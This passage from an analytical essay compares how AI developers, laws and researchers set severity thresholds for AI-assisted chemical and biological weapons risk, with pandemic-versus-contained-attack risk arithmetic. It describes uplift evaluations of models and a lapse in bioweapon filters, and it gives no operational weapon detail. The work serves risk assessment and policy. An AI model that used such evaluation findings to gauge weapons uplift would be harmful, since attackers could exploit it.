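| Fouchier | An infection spreads from Fouchier's laboratory | Less than once in 33 billion years |

The first two rows differ largely because they measure different things. Klotz and Sylvester assumed a 0.3 percent yearly chance of an escape from each laboratory, then added up the risk across 42 laboratories and many years. An escape might not cause a pandemic. If 5 to 60 percent of escapes did, their assumption would imply a 0.015 to 0.18 percent chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year, close to the estimate by Lipsitch and Inglesby.

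Even in the same units, the chance that Lipsitch and Inglesby gave is about 3 million to 33 million times as high as Fouchier's. They used an average for many laboratories, which Fouchier argued did not apply to a specially designed one. He reduced the risk to allow for extra precautions, such as vaccinating staff and isolating anyone who might have been exposed. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that the evidence did not support such large reductions.

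Giving a safer laboratory a lower risk is reasonable, but multiplying the reductions from many precautions assumes that the precautions fail independently. Suppose a laboratory has six precautions, each of which fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, all six fail together only once in a trillion times. But if a single mistake that defeats all six happens once in a million times, the true risk is about a million times higher than that estimate.

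In 2014 the CDC disclosed that one of its laboratories had sent out a sample of a relatively mild bird flu virus without realising that it also contained the dangerous H5N1 virus. Nobody fell ill, but staff who think a sample is harmless have no reason to isolate themselves or take antiviral drugs after an accident. An estimate of less than once in 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe, suggests that the calculation left out this kind of failure.

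Severity explains little of the gap with Fouchier, but it explains most of the range that Lipsitch and Inglesby gave. Their highest estimate of expected deaths is 700 times their lowest, because the implied toll of a pandemic varies seventyfold, from 20 million to 1.4 billion deaths, while its probability varies only about tenfold. Even 20 million is eight times Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths for an epidemic that takes off. Using Righetti's average, the expected toll would be only 250 to 2,500 deaths per laboratory per year. Reporting the probability of a pandemic separately from its toll would show which of the two people disagree about.

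In 2016 the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific completed *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research*, an independent review commissioned by the US National Institutes of Health. Gryphon mostly compared gain-of-function experiments with work on existing strains, because it judged the data on human error in laboratories too poor for reliable absolute estimates. If accidents are equally likely with both strains, their frequency cancels out of the comparison and need not be known. A strain that is twice as likely to spread widely after an accident, and kills three times as many people when it does, then carries six times the risk.

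That helps a laboratory choose between two experiments, but not decide whether either is safe enough, since six times a tiny risk may still be tiny. As with the DHS percentages, that decision requires an absolute estimate of the risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby used an infection rate of 0.2 percent per laboratory-year, based on four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years. Those data are consistent with a true rate from 0.05 to 0.5 percent. Better reporting of accidents would narrow this range. With ten times as many laboratory-years and 40 infections, the highest plausible rate would be about twice the lowest.

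## Where AI developers and laws draw the severity line

A company or legislature has to decide how much harm is too much, even when it has a good absolute estimate of the risk, and the answers so far differ enormously. California's law on advanced AI covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons refers to events at least comparable to COVID-19. WHO estimates that COVID-19 caused 22.1 million excess deaths, more than 400,000 times California's threshold of 50.

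### Anthropic's thresholds from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, had two capability thresholds for CBRN weapons. A model reached CBRN-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons and use them. It reached CBRN-4 if it could substantially improve the weapons development of a moderately resourced state.

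The policy's main table of thresholds set no minimum for how much harm a weapon could do, so its wording treated help with a poison that could kill 30 people the same as help with something that could start a pandemic. The thresholds depended on who would gain the ability and how much the model would help them, which mostly affects the likelihood of harm. Anthropic's reason for CBRN-3 also concerned likelihood, namely that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this kind of damage.

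Anthropic has said that it made biological weapons a major initial focus of its tests and safeguards because of how severe their consequences could be.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite released in February 2026, added severity to the wording of its weapons thresholds and removed nuclear and radiological weapons from them. The threshold for known weapons still referred to people with basic technical backgrounds but added that the weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The threshold for novel weapons required potential damages "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19".

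Three months later the company revised the novel-weapons threshold in version 3.3, explaining only that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, left the threshold unchanged. A footnote now defines the required severity as consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19".

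Although this lowered the bar for severity, a model must be more capable to meet the threshold in version 3.4 than in version 3.0. Under version 3.0, it was enough for a model to significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support. Under version 3.4, the model must be able to replace scarce human expertise. It must enable a team with millions of dollars and recently qualified scientists from leading universities to do work that would require one of a few hundred top specialists if there were no AI models better than those of 2023.

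The stricter test of ability matters more now. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic accepts in its August risk report that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers, but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. Under the February wording, the same finding might have satisfied the test of ability, leaving only severity to assess.

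Mowshowitz accepts that replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic now considers only that route. He also expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. The lower severity bar is some evidence against that explanation for Anthropic's change, because a company that only wanted to avoid its own threshold would have had no reason to lower the bar. But the lower bar makes no difference until a model passes the ability test.

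The consequences of crossing a threshold changed too. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to have stronger safeguards before releasing a model that had reached CBRN-3. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has separated its own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if its competitors do not. For novel weapons, it plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise governments on detecting and responding to the threat. Under the more demanding industry-wide recommendation, developers would need a strong argument that using or stealing a model would not make even well-resourced attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with such weapons.

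### What counts as comparable to COVID-19

Anthropic does not specify how to measure the pandemic's severity. In its February risk report, it quotes estimates of 7 to 13 million excess deaths, well below WHO's later figure. It also quotes estimates of lost output ranging from $8.5 trillion over two years to $28 trillion over six. A weapon that could kill 8 million people would be comparable to COVID-19 by the lowest estimate of deaths, but only about a third as severe by WHO's.

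The policy also does not state how likely a catastrophe must be for an agent to have the "potential" to cause it. Righetti's average epidemic kills 2.5 million people, far fewer than COVID-19 did, but if deaths follow a log-normal curve with Righetti's range, about 1 epidemic in 75 would kill more than 22.1 million. An agent could therefore have the potential for a catastrophe like COVID-19 even if most of the epidemics it caused were much smaller.

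Moving the line from "far beyond" to "comparable" also has a smaller effect than readers might expect. Suppose "far beyond" meant ten times as many deaths. On the heavy-tailed curve in the earlier worked example, epidemics ten times as deadly are only about a third as common, so the lower threshold covers about three times as many possible epidemics. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic still anticipates potential damage at least ten times that of COVID-19 in its August report, although it considers human extinction from a pathogen alone implausible.

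Anthropic's threshold doesn't mention transmission between people, and it covers chemical as well as biological weapons. But the comparison with COVID-19 sets the severity so high that it excludes almost every contained attack, which in effect separates contagious agents from contained weapons. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed about 140,000 people, less than 1 percent of the pandemic's excess deaths.

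The threshold for known weapons makes no such separation. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and deliberately does not adopt any law's figures. A chemical attack that killed 500 people would hardly destabilise global systems, yet the threshold includes chemical weapons. Without a figure, an outside reader cannot tell how deadly a known weapon must be to meet it.

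### Why Anthropic puts pandemics first

Anthropic gives two main reasons for its current focus on biological threats that could cause a pandemic. First, one attack could do so much harm that the expected harm is substantial even if attempts are rare. Second, AI could make an unusual difference, because lack of knowledge and skill is part of what holds attackers back. Chemical weapons are a lower priority, partly because of the argument that a catastrophe would probably require many separate attacks.

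Two further reasons apply to both chemical and biological weapons. Strong defences against them are harder to build than defences against cyberattacks, and there may be few warning signs. A company that waits for a small incident before acting may not get one, which is more worrying for a contagious agent because the first incident could be a pandemic.

The company generally prioritises threats that are both highly damaging and highly likely, that AI would clearly contribute to, and that seem reasonable given history. It gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or done little damage, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that pattern.

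History supports the focus on pandemics less clearly than the other tests do. Natural diseases have killed far more people than most weapons, but biological attacks by terrorists have killed very few. The case for this focus therefore assumes that a deliberate epidemic could be about as severe as a natural one, and that AI could remove obstacles that have stopped attackers so far. The evidence that AI could do this is mixed, as the trial with 153 beginners showed.

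The expected harm could still be large at a low probability. In the August report, Anthropic calculates that a 1 percent yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage a year. This fits the higher estimates of lost output, since 1 percent of $28 trillion is $280 billion. Counting 22.1 million deaths at the US value of a statistical life that Righetti uses would add about $1.9 trillion a year. Pandemics would still warrant priority at a probability much lower than 1 percent.

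### What a one-phrase rating combines

Anthropic sums up its assessment of each threat in a short phrase. In February it rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. Each rating combines how bad an attack could be, how likely one is, what the models can do and how well the safeguards work. Anthropic uses the same rating for both the risk that its own models add to everyone else's and the risk if every AI company had similar models and practices.

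The risk from novel weapons had the higher rating, even though Anthropic thought the events leading to such an attack were collectively "highly unlikely". The higher rating could reflect greater severity, uncertainty, or weaker safeguards, since the company had not yet extended its main protections to every relevant use. The phrase alone does not show which factor matters most.

A change in a rating is just as hard to interpret. In August the company raised its rating for known weapons to "low" and applied the new rating to February as well, for a reason unrelated to the severity of an attack. The Next Web reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for about 50,000 contractors for eleven months, and that the company had not considered those contractors' systems as a source of risk in its February report. A review found no clearly concerning misuse.

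For novel weapons, the August report gives numbers that show how much one phrase can cover. Mowshowitz describes three estimates:

- a 1 to 10 percent chance that each potential attacker makes a serious attempt
- a 1 to 10 percent chance that an attempt succeeds in creating something much worse than COVID-19
- a 5 to 20 percent chance per decade that someone then uses it or releases it by accident

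Multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 200,000 for each attacker, and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 500. The report's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which fits about ten potential attackers. If the resulting catastrophe killed ten times as many people as COVID-19, the expected toll would be between about 1,100 and 440,000 deaths a year, yet both ends have the same rating, "low".

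Mowshowitz thinks the high end is too low. He notes that, by Anthropic's own account, the first step, an attempt, is probably already happening, because there is credible evidence of secret state weapons programmes. If one state were certain to make an attempt, the other two estimates would put the chance from that state alone at up to 1 in 50 per decade. Anthropic's lower figure for attempts may still be right, because a secret programme need not be trying to make something worse than COVID-19. Publishing the estimates lets critics dispute a particular step, which they could not do if the risk were only described as "low".

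### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which plays a similar role to Anthropic's policy, uses figures instead of a comparison to define severe harm. The April 2025 version sets the threshold at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI uses this definition to decide which dangerous abilities to track. It also considers whether the harm would be instantaneous or impossible to remedy, and both an explosion and an uncontrolled epidemic could meet that test.

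OpenAI's framework bases its thresholds for particular models on what a model can do, as Anthropic's did in 2025. A model has "High" capability in biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helps novices create known threats. It has "Critical" capability if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole process of creating a threat without human intervention when connected to suitable equipment. Neither level depends on whether the threat would spread. OpenAI's example of a highly dangerous new threat is one comparable to those in the top category of a US government list. That category includes diseases that pass between people and diseases that ordinarily do not.

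Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* used the phrase "mass casualty event" in its February 2025 version. The September 2025 version refers instead to uplift for attackers with low to medium resources that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The new wording is closer to a measure of risk, because expected harm includes likelihood, but "severe" could describe either the expected harm or the size of the event. A model that added a 1 percent chance of 100,000 deaths and one that added a 0.01 percent chance of 10 million deaths would both add 1,000 expected deaths. Google DeepMind should treat the two models alike under the first reading, but under the second, the 10 million deaths could matter more. The framework gives no number that would show which reading is correct.

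### California, New York and the European Union

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these company policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The two American laws define severity more precisely than most of the policies do, and their numerical thresholds are much lower.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced AI model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident, such as a model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. The definition excludes risks from information already publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

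The phrase "single incident" treats contained and contagious weapons differently, though perhaps not by design. If an attacker carried out ten separate chemical attacks that each harmed 20 people, the total of 200 would exceed the limit, but no single attack would. If one release infected 20 people and the disease then spread to 200, all the cases would come from the same release. The most natural reading is that they are one incident, even if the epidemic lasted two years, though a court would probably have to decide.

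The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set a higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries and the same threshold of $1 billion in damage. Amendments in 2026 aligned the definition with California's.

The EU sets no equivalent figure. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers models that make CBRN attacks easier or significantly increase their impact. It therefore addresses both likelihood and severity. Companies estimate both for each risk and decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They may express their risk estimates in words, as a matrix or in numbers, so the problems with risk matrices can reappear.

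The code lists features that make a risk more serious for society as a whole. The harm may develop faster than anyone can respond, set off further harm, or be hard to reverse, and a few people may be able to cause a disproportionate amount of it. All of these fit a pandemic better than a release of poison. But the code uses them to help identify risks in general, not to distinguish between kinds of biological or chemical attack.

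| Document | Deaths or serious injuries | Money | Propagation | Actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2, CBRN-3 | No figure | No figure | Not mentioned | People with basic technical backgrounds |
| Anthropic 2.2, CBRN-4 | No figure | No figure | Not mentioned | Moderately resourced states |
| Anthropic 3.0, novel weapons | Far beyond COVID-19 | Far beyond COVID-19 | Implied by the comparison | For example, moderately resourced teams with experts |
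| Anthropic 3.4, known weapons | "Catastrophic", no figure | No figure | Not mentioned | People with basic technical backgrounds |
| Anthropic 3.4, novel weapons | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Implied by the comparison | Well-resourced teams |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not mentioned | Novices for known threats, experts for new ones |
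| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Severe", no figure | No figure | Not mentioned | Attackers with low to medium resources |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in property | Not mentioned | Anyone |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in property | Not mentioned | Anyone |
| EU code of practice | No figure | No figure | Only in general terms, such as speed and cascading harm | Malicious actors |

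### When deaths and dollars disagree

A definition that sets thresholds in both deaths and dollars implies an exchange rate between them. California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion imply $20 million a person, and New York's original thresholds implied $10 million. If OpenAI's "thousands" starts at 2,000 deaths and its "hundreds of billions" at $200 billion, the rate is $100 million a death.

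Righetti uses $8.75 million as the value of a statistical life, which is close to New York's original rate but well below California's and OpenAI's. At that value, $1 billion is equivalent to about 114 deaths, more than twice California's limit. OpenAI's $200 billion is equivalent to about 23,000 deaths, more than eleven times the 2,000 in its definition. Under both definitions, an attack that kills people qualifies at a lower severity than one that only destroys wealth. One could defend the difference by arguing that deaths matter more than their dollar value suggests, but then it should be deliberate, and neither definition includes a reason for it.

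The gap is wider for epidemics. At Righetti's $0.57 million of economic damage per death, an epidemic would have to kill about 350,000 people to cost $200 billion, but it would meet OpenAI's definition after 2,000 deaths. The true death toll needed to reach $200 billion may be lower, because smaller outbreaks cost more per death. California's dollar limit is almost irrelevant to epidemics, because it covers property damage and epidemics mostly harm people's lives, health and income.

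Dollar figures matter more for some contained attacks. Radioactive contamination of a city centre might kill few people but make billions of dollars' worth of buildings unusable, so a definition based only on deaths would exclude it.

The American laws also count a serious injury the same as a death. The Tokyo subway attack killed 14 people and harmed thousands, so whether a similar attack would meet California's threshold depends on how many of the injuries were serious. The anthrax letters infected 22 people, which would be too few to meet that threshold even if every infection counted as a serious injury.

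### One low line for every weapon

A low limit is useful for contagious diseases because nobody can predict how far one will spread. An assessor who cannot tell whether an agent would kill 10,000 people or 10 million can still be confident that an epidemic would harm more than 50. The company then has to assess the risk even if experts still disagree about the reproduction number or the likelihood of extreme outbreaks. A low limit also covers most serious contained attacks, which a comparison with COVID-19 leaves out.

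But a low limit, like the open-ended top band of a risk matrix, groups together attacks of very different severity. Suppose one model adds a 1 percent yearly chance of a chemical attack that kills 60 people, and another adds a 0.01 percent yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million. Both attacks exceed California's limit. The chemical attack adds 0.6 expected deaths a year and the epidemic adds 250, so the second model warrants much stronger safeguards even though it is a hundred times less likely to cause an attack.

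A high threshold can also leave gaps. Suppose a model could replace the experts needed to develop a novel chemical weapon capable of killing 20,000 people. The weapon would fall far below Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, and the threshold for known weapons would not apply to it. OpenAI's definition of severe harm and California's law would both cover it.

How much these errors matter depends on what the limit triggers. SB 53 mainly requires large AI companies to publish their safety policies, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, so setting the limit too low would mean some extra paperwork. A mistake would matter much more under a rule that stopped a company from releasing a model. A limit of 50 injuries would be a poor basis for that rule unless it also accounted for how likely the attack was and how far the harm could spread.

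## Whether AI-assisted biological misuse needs its own framework

An assessor can account for how far harm could spread in at least three ways. One is to put pandemics first and examine other attacks only when time allows. Another is to keep a single framework for all CBRN weapons, so that results are comparable and smaller but more likely attacks get enough attention. A third is to use the same units and the same methods of estimating likelihood for every weapon, but estimate severity separately for agents that spread.

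AI companies have not settled on one approach. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework that treats CBRN risks as one category, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. A month later Anthropic proposed a policy for governments that names biological weapons but not chemical, radiological or nuclear ones.

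### Putting pandemics first

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues in PLOS Computational Biology, makes the fullest argument for this approach. It covers AI models that work with biological data, such as genetic sequences and protein structures. Testing such a model for every possible accident or misuse would take an enormous amount of work, so Pannu and colleagues want developers and governments to test models before release, starting with abilities that could lead to a pandemic in people, or to something similar in animals, plants or the environment.

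They base their case on severity and give little weight to how likely each kind of harm is. Toxins and infections that do not pass between people can hurt large groups, but the harm is "self-limited". An unchecked pandemic strains health systems and forces governments to impose containment measures that also cause harm.

Pannu and colleagues accept that this departs from ordinary biosafety practice, which pays more attention to common, less serious accidents. They do not discuss an advantage of ordinary practice, which is that laboratories can use data from common accidents to learn whether their precautions work, whereas pandemics that have not happened provide no such data.

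They also cite as a precedent a 2024 US policy on risky research, which gave its highest priority to experiments that could increase a pathogen's potential to cause a pandemic. The White House released a new policy in July 2026, but it mostly does not cover AI models. According to the Congressional Research Service, it does not prohibit purely computational work, including developing software that could design new biological agents, unless a party such as a country of concern is involved.

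The paper has several authors from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which has argued for similarly narrow rules since at least 2024. That year, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted guidance that listed "CBRN information" as a risk of generative AI. In its reply, *NIST AI 6001, Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the center objected that the phrase was too broad because it covered general facts about the anthrax bacterium, which add little to the danger, and too narrow because it left out a model that could run an automated laboratory. The center asked NIST to treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons separately because each calls for different precautions, and to start with biological risks that no society should accept.

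A narrow focus would also help companies that employ few biologists. *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment* (Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby, 2025) reports that AI companies repeatedly asked the government which biological risks to test for. At the time, the government had given no clear signal about which risks to test for or how much risk to tolerate. Companies that sell synthetic DNA had faced a similar problem, and official guidance on what to screen for helped them narrow their work. Hopkins and colleagues expect the same approach to leave most biological research and AI development unhindered. In *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)*, a short briefing, the center asks Congress for legislation limited to especially severe risks, such as the creation of pathogens that could cause a "global mass-casualty event".

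This is a sensible way to decide what to test first, but it works less well as a complete assessment, because evaluators would have to know in advance which agents could cause a pandemic. That depends on whether the reproduction number is above 1, which is hardest to tell when it is close to 1. An evaluator who wrongly judged that a disease would die out might never assess it further.

### What AI tools can already do

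In 2025 a committee of the US National Academies examined how much AI tools trained on biological data add to these risks. Its official task already reflected the pandemic-first view, since it concerned transmissible threats that could cause epidemics or pandemics. But the committee's report, the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), found that the tools were most capable where the harm would be most limited:

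| Possible misuse | What the tools could do in 2025 | Likely scale of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Designing toxins and other simple molecules | Already possible | Local |
| Making an existing pathogen more harmful | Some relevant predictions, limited by poor data | Potentially an epidemic or pandemic |
| Designing a virus from scratch | Not possible, and no suitable training data known | Potentially an epidemic or pandemic |

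A strict pandemic-first programme would therefore have set aside the one ability that already existed and watched for two that were limited or absent. That could be right if the other two might develop quickly. The committee recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which the government decides in advance which new datasets or abilities would trigger a fresh assessment. It also stressed that a computer design must be physically produced before it can cause harm, and that production remained a serious obstacle.

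Newer evidence has weakened the conclusion in the last row of the table. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes experiments in which AI models generated complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked. These viruses do not infect people, and no published study has shown that AI can design a working new human pathogen. But one of the committee's triggers for reassessment was a model that could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate, and these results are close enough to justify another assessment.

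AI has done less to overcome the physical obstacles. In a 2026 study that Chan and colleagues cite, beginners with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as beginners with only the internet. The trial with 153 beginners found no comparable gain in laboratory work. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI mainly helps with digital tasks for now, and they also want evaluators to prioritize abilities associated with large-scale harm.

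None of this changes the committee's finding that AI-designed toxins would probably do local harm, because better software would not make them contagious.

### Keeping one framework for every CBRN weapon

Supporters of a single framework can cite the historical record. The anthrax letters are still the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, even though American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes. Since no terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, a company that tested only for pandemic potential would have prepared for none of the chemical or biological attacks that terrorists have carried out.

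The best demonstration of a single framework is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. The researchers first defined who counts as a non-expert, what counts as a serious attack (at least 100 casualties) and how much improvement counts as material uplift, then tested an unreleased AI model in all four CBRN areas.

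The 527 participants had little relevant training and produced only written plans. One group used a search engine, another used the AI model, and the rest wrote plans without the model and then revised them with its help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which the model had influenced. Uplift counted as material only if a score rose by at least a tenth of its scale and the rise was statistically significant, for both new and revised plans.

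Only the radiological part of the study met this standard, and biology showed the least uplift. Amazon added safeguards before releasing the model more widely, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested. An evaluation that put pandemics first would have missed the problem. The experts could only estimate whether each plan would work, so the result does not show that anyone could have carried one out.

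The study also shows why it matters to use the same test in every area. The model gave some expert-level instruction in all four areas, so an evaluator who looked only at the quality of its answers would have flagged all four. When the model was compared with a search engine, only one area was still a concern.

But the study made only uplift comparable across the four areas, not the scale of harm. Under its 100-casualty minimum, an attack that harms 150 people counts the same as an epidemic that harms 15 million. The biological result also comes from one scenario and may not hold for others. Gupta and colleagues conclude that evaluators must assess each area independently, and they expect the scoring and thresholds to need recalibration as models improve.

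The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), based on a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts, warns against importing a "one-size-fits-all" approach from the control of weapons of mass destruction. The warning is based on who can do the most dangerous work, not on the fact that diseases spread. Many existing frameworks assume that only a few well-resourced organisations can do this work, but AI could help beginners do more, while specialised design tools extend what experts can achieve. A filter on a public chatbot may hinder a beginner but do little to stop an expert who uses separate software.

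The difference between helping beginners and helping experts is a good argument for different safeguards for different users, but a weaker one for a separate biological framework, because AI could also help both groups with chemistry. Helping more beginners mainly raises the likelihood of misuse, while extending what experts can do might also raise its severity. An assessor could record both effects within one CBRN framework if it allowed more than a single score.

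The federation also reports that evaluations lag behind the models. One participant observed that research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and used models from 2022. This delay affects every approach, but it is worst for a framework that involves running large human studies in four areas at once.

### Estimating severity separately for agents that spread

An assessor can estimate likelihood, including how much AI changes it, in the same way for every kind of attack, but calculate severity with an exposure model for contained attacks and an epidemic model for self-propagating agents. Both calculations give results in deaths per year and the chance of exceeding various death tolls. The common units make the results comparable, while the separate severity models preserve the difference between 150 casualties and 15 million.

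A framework for AI-assisted misuse should separate threats by whether they can transmit, rather than by whether they are biological. Grey and Segerie call AI-enabled biological weapons a "qualitatively different threat class" because they replicate themselves. Yet their first evidence of AI-enabled biological risk is an experiment in which a drug-discovery model proposed toxic molecules, which cannot replicate. The researcher David Manheim told Transformer that "biorisk is not one thing", and a framework for everything "biological" would repeat the mistake of grouping threats that replicate with threats that cannot.

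Separating severity from likelihood also makes it easier to include accidents. In *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a comment on later NIST guidance, Hanke, Hopkins and colleagues (2025) expect accidents by well-intentioned people to cause a significant share of the harm. A contagious disease spreads in much the same way whether someone releases it by accident or on purpose, so an assessor could use the same severity model for both and change only the likelihood. Hanke and colleagues also ask NIST to link safeguards to levels of harm, which requires some estimate of severity. The NIST draft already singled out transmissible agents that could start an epidemic, so a separate model for them would not be a major change.

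*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* measures cyber harm in dollars and proposes measuring biological harm in casualties. An assessor can convert casualties to dollars using the value of a statistical life, which puts both harms in a common unit. The paper also multiplies expected harm by a factor for how a company releases a model, since a model anyone can download is easier to misuse than one available only to approved customers. The same factor could apply to both contained and contagious threats.

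In the paper's illustrative cyber estimate, public access to an advanced model could add about $68 billion of harm a year, 73 percent of it from common crimes such as phishing. A rare epidemic could add the same average yearly harm, so the assessor has to report the chance of very large losses as well as the average.

The main practical difficulty is missing evidence on how often attempts occur and succeed, so the paper gives no total for biological misuse. A separate severity model would not supply these rates, but an assessor could use it to calculate how high they would have to be before a risk became unacceptable. For example, if a government would tolerate no more than 10 expected deaths a year from one AI model, and a successful release would kill 500,000 people on average, the AI model could add no more than one successful release every 50,000 years.

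### What each approach would change

Suppose a company is about to release an AI model without knowing how it would affect the risk of biological attacks and epidemics. The model would add 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a contained attack that would kill 200 people, and 0.02 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that would kill 2.5 million people on average.

| | Pandemics first | One CBRN framework | Separate severity model |
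|---|---|---|---|
| What the company tests | Abilities that could lead to a pandemic, then others if time allows | All four CBRN areas, by the same rules | All four areas, with the most effort where one attack could do the most harm |
| How it records severity | Whether a pandemic is possible | Whether an attack would pass a common minimum, such as 100 casualties | A range of death tolls, from a model suited to how the harm grows |
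| What it finds | The epidemic risk, and perhaps not the other | Both risks, with the contained attack 100 times as large an increase | 4 added deaths a year from the contained attack and 500 from the epidemic |
| What it does first | Strengthens safeguards against epidemics | Strengthens safeguards against the contained attack | Strengthens safeguards against epidemics, and records the other risk |

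The pandemic-first company makes the right first decision with the least work. If it then releases the model without further tests, the risk of the contained attack remains. That may be acceptable for a small company that has the resources for only one set of tests, but it is harder to justify for a large one.

The company with a single framework finds every case but could rank them in the wrong order. It could correct this by adding higher severity levels, as a government could with a risk matrix. If it then used an epidemic model to decide which level applied, it would in effect have adopted the separate severity model. The two approaches are therefore closer than they seem, and differ mostly in how much detail they include in the shared framework.

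The separate severity model gives the most useful answer but takes the most work, because the company has to estimate the chance of take-off, choose a largest plausible death toll and explain both. If the company used Righetti's range of death tolls, it would also report a yearly chance of about 0.01 percent that its AI model leads to an epidemic with more than 1 million deaths. A regulator might care more about that figure than about the average of 500 deaths.

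### Whether rare extremes swamp everything else

Critics could object that pandemics will dominate any assessment that counts them properly. A 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of 100 million deaths adds 10,000 expected deaths a year, far more than terrorists have caused with chemical and biological weapons. If that probability is only a guess, the whole assessment depends on a guess. Transformer describes the warnings of catastrophe as resting on limited evidence and theoretical problems. In Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes, argued that governments need to understand what biological AI models can do before regulating them.

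An assessor can leave out the most extreme outcomes to check whether a result depends on them. In the earlier example, if every epidemic that kills more than 10 million people is excluded, the remaining epidemics kill an average of 316,000 people. With a 20 percent chance of take-off, a release of a contagious agent would kill about 63,000 people on average, or 316 times as many as a contained attack that kills 200. Raising the cap to 1 billion deaths increases the ratio to about 3,200.

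The cap therefore greatly affects the size of the estimate but often doesn't change the ranking. The contained attack would be the larger risk under both caps if it were at least 3,200 times as likely as the self-propagating one, and the smaller risk under both if it were less than 316 times as likely. Between those two figures, the ranking depends on the cap, and the assessor should say so rather than choose a cap that decides the ranking.

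Funding should also depend on how much harm a safeguard would prevent, not only on the size of the risk. In the example of the new AI model, a filter that halved the added risk of a contained attack would save 2 lives a year on average. An equally expensive measure that reduced the added epidemic risk by 0.1 percent would save an average of 0.5 lives a year. The filter would be the better use of the money, even though the epidemic is by far the larger risk. But a measure that reduced the added epidemic risk by only 0.4 percent would save as many lives as the filter.

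### Whether secrecy prevents proper review

Some evidence about biological misuse is too dangerous to publish. Righetti withheld some details for this reason. A framework centred on pandemics would depend even more on such evidence. A company could then use secret results to justify a restriction that favoured it, or to claim that a risky model was safe, and outsiders could not check the results.

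The Federation of American Scientists suggests publishing general findings and sharing sensitive details with selected people through protected channels. Hanke and colleagues support a similar proposal in the NIST draft to give some information only to a limited group, including government and independent evaluators. They add that this group would need strong cybersecurity, because so much sensitive information in one place would attract spies and criminals. OODA Loop's *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a comparable system for certain biological data, modelled on the handling of sensitive health records.

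An assessor can publish much of a severity estimate, including the expected deaths for several reproduction numbers, death rates and responses, without naming a disease or describing how anyone could obtain it. Epidemiologists can then check the calculation. The secret evidence mainly concerns likelihood. Independent reviewers who have seen it can publish their own probabilities even if they cannot publish their reasons. The public would still have to trust the reviewers, but it could see whether they disagreed with the company and by how much.

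### Whether defences against natural pandemics are enough

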